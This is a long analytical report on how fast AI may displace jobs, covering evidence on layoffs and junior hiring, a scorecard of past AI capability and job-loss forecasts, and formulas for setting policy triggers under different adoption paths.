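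The October note also argued that companies tend to save automation layoffs for downturns. A month later, the bank forecast one more year of few hires and few layoffs, and expected AI displacement to have "a larger impact in subsequent years" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Unlike a slow path, such a delay can concentrate displacement in fewer years. If a ten-year transition starts with three quiet years but still ends on schedule, the 9% falls within seven years and the peak rises from 0.9 points to 1.3.

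### Whether the historical rule will hold for AI

The best reason to trust the rule is that people keep finding new kinds of work. Goldman Sachs calculates that about 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. The economy also creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. Displacing 15 million workers evenly over a decade would add 1.5 million job losses a year, and Briggs notes that a 5% faster pace of job creation would absorb them. But job creation would have to rise by about 11% at the worst point of the five-year S-curve, and by 25% if half the losses came in one year.

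Pierfrancesco Mei, a Goldman Sachs economist, has early evidence from workers who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei found these effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology. But his sample covers a period of low unemployment and few layoffs, when D should be at its shortest.

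A rule estimated from gradual change is least reliable when change is fast. An extra 1.5 points of productivity growth from one technology would already be large beside the usual 2% a year, and an extra 5 points would be far outside the historical record. The rule is also an average over good and bad years. Briggs found that productivity gains from technology raised unemployment by an additional 0.1 to 0.2 points when it was already rising.

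Korinek and Suh raise a more basic objection, which is that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. In that case, D grows without limit for some workers and u keeps accumulating. Goldman Sachs acknowledges that human labour could become redundant in much of production, but considers this unlikely. The 0.3 rule can't be used to judge how likely it is, because nothing similar happened in the years the rule describes.

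### Retirement and fewer recruits

Slow change hurts less partly because an occupation can shrink through retirement instead of layoffs. Suppose people work for 40 years, so about 2.5% of an occupation retires each year. Suppose also that the 7% of jobs lost to AI are all in occupations that employ a quarter of the workforce, so these occupations lose 28% of their jobs. If the loss is spread evenly over ten years, it is 2.8% a year, and retirement covers nearly all of it as long as employers stop hiring. If the loss happens within six months, retirement covers just over 1%, and about 27% of the workers in these occupations lose their jobs.

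Young people can also avoid a shrinking occupation if they see it shrinking before they train for it. Mei found that college students are increasingly choosing majors that lead to jobs with less AI exposure. If adoption is fast, however, the job market can change a lot during a four-year degree, and students who graduate during the change have the least chance to adjust.

Experienced workers are much less mobile. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that only 2.7% of workers in American routine jobs moved to unaffected occupations each year as automation advanced. At that rate, it would take about 26 years for half of them to leave. In the meantime, most stayed employed in the same kind of work at lower pay, a loss that the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

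When firms shrink by not recruiting, they also shift the harm to people who have never had the job. A graduate whom nobody hires isn't displaced in the sense used here, so f excludes them, although u should include them. Goldman Sachs tries to count this group in its separate estimate of 3% for slower hiring.

### The economic case for slowing automation at first

Two economic models conclude that a government should tax automation temporarily, even if automation makes everyone richer in the end.

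*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models displaced workers who need time to find a new occupation and can't borrow enough against their future wages to maintain their spending until then. A firm deciding whether to automate discounts future profits at the market interest rate and ignores that automation cuts workers' pay in the years when they most need the money. Firms therefore automate too fast, and a government can improve efficiency by slowing them down, even if it doesn't care about inequality.

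Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to American wages in automated occupations since 1980. Without a tax, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years; with the best tax, it takes 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It raises the welfare of workers in automated occupations by the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, so the gain for society as a whole is 0.20%. The government could instead give the average worker in an automated occupation about $20,000, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that this would cost far more than the United States spends on its existing programme for workers displaced by trade.

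Lehr and Restrepo reach a similar tax with a simpler model. The wage in an exposed occupation can't be higher than the cost of having a machine do the job, so a 10% tax on the machine allows a 10% higher wage. They calculate that the best tax on technology that replaced routine work would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and would then have fallen, to about 1% by 2020 under their least gradual assumptions. Routine workers' incomes fell by 12% over the first fifteen years, and the tax would have turned their overall welfare loss of 1% to 3% into a gain of up to 1%.

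The tax costs little because it mainly discourages uses of the machine that were barely profitable. Slowing the technology itself costs more because it also delays the best uses, and Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from doing so in any of the cases they study. By a rough calculation, if AI raises output by 15%, getting there evenly over ten years instead of five forgoes about 38% of one year's output. The displaced workers in the earlier example lose about 7% of one year's work on either path, so the delay is worth it only if a crowded job market does a great deal of extra damage.

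Levy Yeyati also finds that the best speed of adoption is slower than the one firms choose, but his model includes a second remedy. Better retraining raises the best speed because it lets the labour market absorb a faster inflow of displaced workers. He recommends building that capacity before allowing adoption to accelerate.

All three results depend on how easily workers can change jobs. Lehr and Restrepo applied their method to Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply in 1990, and found that the speed of the cuts would have been right only if about 20% of affected workers could change jobs each year. They estimated that 3% could. The models describe technology that replaces workers, but a tax on AI would also fall on uses that help workers unless officials could tell the two apart. If firms learn from one another's use of AI, adoption may start out too slow, which would weaken the case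 for a tax. Lehr and Restrepo leave out this effect and say their tax should be added to any subsidy it justifies.

### What has happened so far

Layoffs in the United States are unusually low. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to 7 November 2026, the lowest since the series began, and employers laid off 1% of their staff in September. Hiring is also weak, at 3.4% of payrolls. If AI is reducing employment, it is mostly doing so by leading employers to advertise fewer jobs, as we would expect on a slow path of adoption.

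The strongest evidence for that comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and reduced hiring explains more of the young workers' gap than departures do.

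The effect on total employment is small, even if AI caused all of it. People aged 22 to 25 were 7.4% of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the jobs missing among these workers amount to about 0.9% of the sample's employment. Exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than of national employment, which makes the national effect smaller. Employment rose by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

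Economists disagree about what caused the fall in junior hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms had overhired during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to train beginners. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises one study that attributes the fall to remote work and a Danish study that finds the same age pattern whether or not firms encourage AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found shrinks when they account for education, partly predates ChatGPT, and is smaller in national surveys. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and the lab's *Canaries Dashboard* attributes the earlier part mostly to causes other than AI.

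The gap since then is harder to explain without AI. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them instead of helping with them. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. It is reasonable to think AI explains part of the gap, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

Studies of the whole labour market find little effect from AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's data report any effect of AI on their employment, and as many report gains as losses. These findings are compatible with the payroll records,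 because a loss of less than 1% of jobs, concentrated among people in their early twenties, would barely change a national average.

Employers' explanations for job cuts are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment. They blamed AI for 120,136 announced cuts in the first nine months of 2026, more than they attributed to any other cause. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the count fell to about 1,200 in October. SIEPR notes that some of the cuts blamed on AI look like attempts to free up cash for AI spending or to undo earlier over-hiring.

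Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimated that AI's net effect over the previous year was to cut payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month and raise unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. The simple model gives nearly the same answer, since 16,000 jobs a month is 0.12% of American payrolls a year, which with a D of one year means 0.12 points of unemployment. The bank thinks the true effect is probably smaller, because its method misses much of the hiring for data centres and the extra demand from higher productivity.

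At a net 16,000 jobs a month, AI would take almost 80 years to displace the 15 million workers in the bank's forecast. Without subtracting the jobs AI added in other occupations, the rate is about 25,000 a month, and it would still take 50 years. Displacement would therefore soon have to become several times faster than it is now to reach 15 million within a decade, and the size of the peak in unemployment depends on how abruptly it speeds up.

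## How AI forecasts built on each path have fared

Some forecasts about AI have now reached their dates, so anyone can compare the paths they assumed with what happened.

Most of the scored forecasts concern AI capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own and several from LEAP, a forecasting panel he belongs to. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, reviewed its 2022 tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scores the early predictions of *AI 2027*, a scenario the two published with three co-authors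 in April 2025. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt scored predictions by forecasters he had recruited in 2021.

Forecasts about jobs rarely give both a date and a number. The most famous ones were made between 2013 and 2017. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives verdicts on a few newer ones.

Few forecasters state which curve they have in mind. METR, Cotra and *AI 2027* did, but most of the other paths in the table are judged from the predicted figures and marked "inferred". "Gradual" covers both a straight line and a slow exponential, because a single figure can fit either. For example, Steinhardt's forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in about a year, which could mean adding about six points a year or nearly doubling every year.

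| Forecast | Path | Prediction | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | Gradual (inferred) | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Gradual (inferred) | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold at the maths olympiad by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Nearly ruled out what happened |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Gradual (inferred) | AI solves a famous open maths problem around 2054 | AI solution published in September 2026 | About 28 years too late |
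| METR's trend, March 2025 | Exponential | Time horizon of just over 3 hours by February 2026 | About 12 hours | Nearly 4 times too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Faster than exponential | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Faster than exponential | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion | $27 billion too low |
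| Todd, 2025 | Between two exponentials | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | At least 62 points too low |
| Todd, 2025 | Between two exponentials | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least 30 points too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Exponential | 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | At least 16 hours too low |
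| Most LEAP forecasters, 2025 | Gradual (inferred) | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | 1.7 points too low |
| Superforecasters, 2025–26 | Gradual (inferred) | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | At least 5 months too late |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | None stated | 47% of US jobs at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two | No mass job loss by 2026 | Not a forecast of losses |
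| Hinton, 2016 | Threshold (inferred) | AI outperforms radiologists within 5 years, perhaps 10 | Hospitals still train and hire them | Too early |
| International Transport Forum, 2017 | Rapid adoption scenario | Up to 4.4 million truck drivers redundant by 2030 | More US truck drivers in 2024 than in 2016 | Due in 2030 |
| Altman, 2025 | Threshold (inferred) | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | The Ledger marks it as missed | No number to compare |

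The stepwise and S-curve paths are missing here. Nobody seems to have published and scored a stepwise forecast, and the best-known S-curve forecast of capability is the sigmoid whose ceiling new models passed in early 2026. Goldman Sachs's ten-year job forecast is also missing because most of its ten years are still to come.

### Why most capability forecasts ran low

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd finds that advances these leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

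He gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often picked a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the choice is between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, the slow trend multiplies the time horizon by 11 over two years and the fast one by 64. A forecaster who picks the geometric midpoint, 26, will be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 whichever trend is right. Picking the middle is a reasonable hedge if the two trends are equally likely, but the forecast will look bad afterwards.

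The second reason is that he read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. On most benchmarks, steady progress multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose the best score is 2% and the odds double every four months. After four months the score is 4%. A forecaster who keeps adding two points every four months will expect 14% after two years, but the actual score will be 57%.

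The scale can't explain the whole miss on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Todd had forecast a score of 97% in 2030, but scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. That rise multiplied the odds of success by more than 23, so the odds doubled about every two months.

Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in maths. In the December 2024 survey in the table, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

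Steinhardt's forecasters guessed too high on one test, in which someone alters images to fool the model. They predicted 70.4%, and the best result was 66.6%. They guessed slightly too low on a video-recognition test, predicting 73.0% against an actual 75.3%. They missed by more on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where they predicted 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Both large misses involved language models.

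The MATH result also shows how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on its deadline. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared in the last days of the forecast period. The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%, so if the deadline had been two weeks earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The results of the 2022 tournament agree with Todd's review. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and subject experts gave 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the superforecasters' problem was specific to AI. The institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, and it found no clear evidence that even the group's median did. But many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, for which such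 a rule is bound to do well.

Forecasters who extended an exponential were roughly right about the shape but underestimated the rate. METR's seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model when that paper came out, had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. Extending the seven-month trend from there gives a horizon of just over three hours in early 2026 and 12 hours in February 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year earlier.

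AI's hacking skills also improved faster than estimated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how, in November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did significantly better than that trend. Task length grows 5.9-fold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight.

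Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. In March, after the February reading for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's November update put the best model at about a working week, far above the January median but well under half of the March figure. Unless there is another big jump in December, the first forecast will have been too low and the second too high. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

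Some forecasts made by extending trend lines have done well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals' lead had grown from 8.9 points in late 2024 to 20 by the second quarter of 2025, so anyone who extended the trend from those few quarters would have predicted that the bots would fall further behind.

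Official forecasts for solar power were wrong in a similar way for years. In 2009, the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, but the world passed that figure in 2016. The agency's outlooks repeatedly assumed that the world would install about as much solar each year as it had just installed, while actual installations kept growing. The agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, which partly excuses the error. But expecting other technologies to grow as solar did is no safer as a general rule. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

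### Forecasts that expected acceleration

*AI 2027* assumed faster-than-exponential growth, with AI speeding up its own development until it could do all the research itself. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The biggest shortfall they listed was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score rose only 2.5 points. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to reach $500 billion instead of the predicted two. Its revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

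Progress on time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate, almost exactly matched the typical path in the forecasters' underlying model. But it was only 66% as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error.

The scenario's overall grade has since improved. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that on this estimate AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. METR's assessment is heavily redacted, covers one company, and gives a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times the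 earlier pace. Still, within nine months the scenario went from looking about 50% too fast to looking too slow on one important measure.

The forecasters' own expectations moved just as quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because they now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. By August his median was November 2027. A few months of data can move a forecast that assumes accelerating progress by years, because the forecast date is very sensitive to the current rate of progress.

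Other forecasts of rapid acceleration were wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly compelling arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, the best model METR had measured by then, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Models passed eight hours about six months later, so the fast forecast was off by less than many of the slow ones.

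A forecast can also underestimate how AI performs on tests while overestimating how it performs at work. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied that AI could complete tasks 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam compares this with company figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, and some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible. These caveats are unlikely to account for a gap of more than a hundredfold, and job forecasts depend on the workplace figure.

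### Forecasts of job loss

The most quoted of these forecasts comes from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. In 2013, they asked experts to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on the answers and applied it to 702 occupations, using nine measures such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They estimated that about 47% of American workers were in occupations with more than a 70% probability of being automatable, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, so the figure isn't quite a forecast.

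"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, gave heavy truck drivers a 79% probability of automation, software developers who write applications 4% and mathematicians 5%, on the theory that creative work would resist computers the longest. That order now looks partly reversed. By 2026, AI was solving famous maths problems and writing a great deal of software, while most trucks still had drivers. Economists also objected to treating whole occupations as automatable. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers do, and in 2016 estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 rich countries were at high risk.

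Geoffrey Hinton made a bolder prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would be better at the work within five years, or possibly ten. Both periods have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology programmes were offering a record number of training places. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent a little over a third of their time interpreting images. The rest of the job includes talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and training juniors. Software that read every scan perfectly would leave most of that work in place, and cheaper scans might lead doctors to order more of them.

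Driverless trucks have followed a similar course so far. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body based at the OECD, described a scenario in which up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million truck drivers in the United States and Europe would no longer be needed by 2030. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to nearly 2.1 million in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. For the scenario to come true, most of the industry would have to switch to driverless trucks within a few years of that first route.

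Truck driving also appeared in a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent expected AI to drive trucks better than people by 2027 and to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Chatbots could write such essays by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast. The forecast for truck driving, a physical job done on public roads under strict safety rules, will probably prove too early.

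The newer predictions in the Ledger were mostly about speed. The Ledger tracks 12 predictions, and five had been settled by August 2026. The prediction that AI would win gold at the maths olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed. These were Hinton's and three predictions that, by the end of 2025, AI would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, and be smarter than any human.

Forecasts that expected slow adoption have also missed, though by less. At the end of 2025, the share of work tasks done with AI's help was over 40% higher than most LEAP forecasters had expected. In a separate survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies earned in 2025. American firms also adopted AI faster than the OECD's 2024 scenarios implied, though more slowly than the firms had expected in late 2023.

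### How far the pattern can be trusted

On this record, gradual forecasts of capability ran too low, while fast forecasts ran somewhat too high in 2025 and have since been closer. Forecasts of quick job loss ran too high, and gradual forecasts of job loss have been about right. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one, apart from a possible effect on young workers in exposed occupations. Capability has grown faster than METR's original exponential and, on most measures, a little slower than *AI 2027*, while total employment has hardly moved. The low capability forecasts and the high job-loss forecasts differ in speed as well as subject, so they don't by themselves show that forecasters underrate AI and overrate its effects.

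Capability forecasts look worse than they are because the ones that are too low can be proven wrong early. A prediction that AI will score 32% by the end of 2026 is proven too low as soon as a model scores 40%, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Anyone who scores forecasts in October will therefore find many that were too low and few that were too high. Todd, for example, suspects his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too optimistic, but he can't count it as a miss yet.

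Threshold forecasts of job loss are hard to test before their deadline. Suppose someone had predicted in 2013 that 47% of jobs would disappear within 20 years. If the losses followed a straight line, about 31% of jobs should have gone by 2026, so that version is clearly wrong. If they followed a threshold path, there might be no visible losses until shortly before 2033, so 13 years without large losses are only slight evidence against that version. Hinton's forecast can be judged now because its last date has passed.

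The record is also short, and its results are not independent. The speed-up in AI progress that began in 2024 affected FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench, time horizons and revenue at once, so four forecasts that missed it are closer to one mistake than to four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, concludes that too few forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no consistent link to their views on long-term risks.

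Famous predictions are also a biased sample. The Ledger is meant to record the "loudest" ones, which are usually extreme, so one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Many people must have expected radiologists to keep their jobs, but that prediction didn't make headlines. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because the institute fixed the questions in advance and scored every one that came due, but none of the results it highlights is about jobs.

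Whether a vaguely worded forecast came true can depend on how it is read. An AI agent could "join the workforce" by doing one task at one company or by replacing a department. "90% of code" could mean code at one AI company or in the whole world. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that AI may match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends hold, a claim that could not be proved wrong before the mid-2030s. Sarma and colleagues give an example from a survey of AI researchers, in which the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap reflects a real difference between what AI can do and how it is used. But neither date is a firm expectation, because a survey one year earlier had put the first 13 years later and the second 48 years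 later.

The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is about labour-force participation in OECD countries and others are about AI, so the institute will be able to compare the same forecasters' accuracy on both.

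## When a trigger should fire under each path

A policy is ready in time if its trigger fires at least one lead time before the damage reaches the harm limit. Suppose a government can measure the share of jobs AI has displaced and uses it as its indicator. The latest safe trigger level is then the share displaced one lead time before the damage reaches the limit, which the government can calculate only by assuming a path.

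### Working backwards from the harm limit

Let H be the harm limit and L the lead time in years. On a linear path that rises by r points a year, the indicator is rL points below the limit with L years to go, so

trigger level = H − rL

On an exponential path with a doubling time of d years, the indicator halves for every d years counted back from the limit:

trigger level = H × 2^(−L/d)

On an S-curve with ceiling K and steepness k, the ratio of jobs already displaced to jobs that AI has yet to displace grows by a factor of e^k each year. At the limit this ratio is H/(K − H), so L years earlier it is H/(K − H) divided by e^(kL). Converting that back into a share of jobs gives

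trigger level = K / (1 + (K/H − 1) × e^(kL))

Suppose a policy takes two years to build and must be ready by the time AI has displaced 10% of jobs. If losses rise by one percentage point a year, the policy should be triggered when they reach 8%. If losses double every year, the trigger level is 2.5%. If they follow an S-curve that levels off at 20% and takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling (k = 1), it is 2.4%. If the same climb takes ten years (k = 0.44), it is 5.9%. The trigger level for the fast S-curve is close to the exponential one and far from the slow S-curve's, so it depends on the path's speed as well as its shape.

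The trigger also depends on the ceiling. If the fast S-curve levels off at 100% of jobs instead of 20%, its trigger falls to 1.5%. If it levels off at 9%, job losses never reach the limit and the government doesn't need the policy, but a trigger set at 2.5% would still fire.

On very fast paths, the formula gives trigger levels too low for any survey to detect. If job losses doubled every four months, as METR's time horizons recently have, the trigger level would be 0.16%, or about 250,000 American jobs.

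### The cost of assuming the wrong path

The table shows what share of jobs AI has displaced by the time the policy starts, two years after the trigger fires. The limit is still 10%.

| Actual path | Right trigger | Trigger at 2.5% | Trigger at 5.9% | Trigger at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one point a year | 8% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 10% |
| Slow S-curve (k = 0.44) | 5.9% | 5.1% | 10% | 12% |
| Exponential, doubling yearly | 2.5% | 10% | 24% | 32% |
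| Fast S-curve (k = 1) | 2.4% | 10% | 15% | 17% |

If a government expects job losses to rise in a straight line and sets its trigger at 8%, but losses double every year, it gets only four months' notice. Its policy then starts 20 months late, when 32% of jobs have gone. If it sets the trigger at 2.5% and losses follow the linear path, the policy is ready five and a half years early. That wastes money, but the government can estimate the amount in advance, whereas the harm from starting late keeps growing for as long as the losses do.

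A trigger can also fire when a projection from the indicator's recent speed reaches the limit within one lead time, but the government still has to choose how to project. If losses go from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year brings them to a 10% limit in three years, while continued doubling does so in 16 months. With a two-year lead time, only the second projection would fire the trigger. Speed is also harder to measure than level, because the difference between two readings contains the errors of both.

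### Paths that jump

None of these formulas works for a jump. If jumps arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one within a two-year lead time is 63%, whether losses stand at 1% or 9%. The current level only determines whether the next jump would cross the limit. If no jump is bigger than 4 points, and two rarely come close together, the government needs a policy ready once losses pass 6%. If a jump can be 12 points, losses can go from zero past the limit in one step, so no trigger level is low enough.

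Job figures give no warning on a threshold path either, because they don't change until firms switch to AI, but AI's price may. In the earlier example of a clerk who costs $40 a task, AI's price two years before the firm switches is about $49 if it falls by 10% a year, and $160 if it halves every year. A government could set its trigger at one of those prices.

The same calculation works for reliability. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the rate at which AI fails at text-based work tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If firms stop checking AI's work once it fails 10% of the time, the failure rate two years earlier would be between 16% and 19%, and the trigger would be set there. But nobody knows the failure rate at which firms stop checking, and it probably differs between occupations. Success rates in the study also differed, averaging 50% on legal tasks and 69% on the written tasks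 of installation and repair workers, so a trigger based on the average for all work could fire too late for some occupations and too early for others.

Coordination between AI agents would be the hardest cause to build a trigger on. Imas and colleagues suggest measuring how output grows as identical copies of a model are added, which would supply an indicator. But a trigger also needs the indicator's critical value and how fast the indicator is approaching it, and nobody has measured either for real firms.

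*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Dutch national flood and water programme chose what to monitor. Measurements close to a cause, such as sea level, usually contain less noise and give earlier warnings than measurements of damage, which many other things affect. For this reason, the programme tracks global sea level as well as the level on the Dutch coast. However, officials find damage more convincing because their policies are meant to prevent it. They would likewise find AI prices less convincing than measures of harm. Like adoption figures, AI prices would also produce more false alarms than job figures.

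A shorter lead time helps on every path. If the government can cut it from two years to six months, the four trigger levels become 9.5%, 8.9%, 7.6% and 7.1%, so a single trigger at 7% would be on time on any of the four paths. If losses jumped instead, workers would go without help for six months rather than two years.

Passing a law and building an organisation to carry it out usually take up most of a policy's lead time, and a government can do both before it knows whether it will need the policy. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting some programmes on a small scale now, such as a modernised version of US help for workers who lose jobs to imports. Officials could expand an existing programme faster than they could create one. Dynan and colleagues cite the "China shock" as a warning, because much of the policy debate about the surge of Chinese imports began only after the damage to American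 workers and towns was deeply entrenched. They don't estimate what early programmes would cost if AI displaced few workers, but they think the cost might not be large, since trade and older technologies will keep displacing people anyway.

If a policy has a long lead time that can't be shortened, and acting late would be very damaging, the remaining choice is to act before any signal appears. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen reach this conclusion about some flood defences, and note that abrupt changes are the least likely to give a signal.

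### Noise, persistence and false alarms

Every indicator also contains measurement error. Suppose the true share of displaced jobs has settled at 1.5%, the trigger is at 2.5%, and the survey has a standard error of half a percentage point. Each month there is about a 2.3% chance that the reading exceeds the trigger by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 24%.

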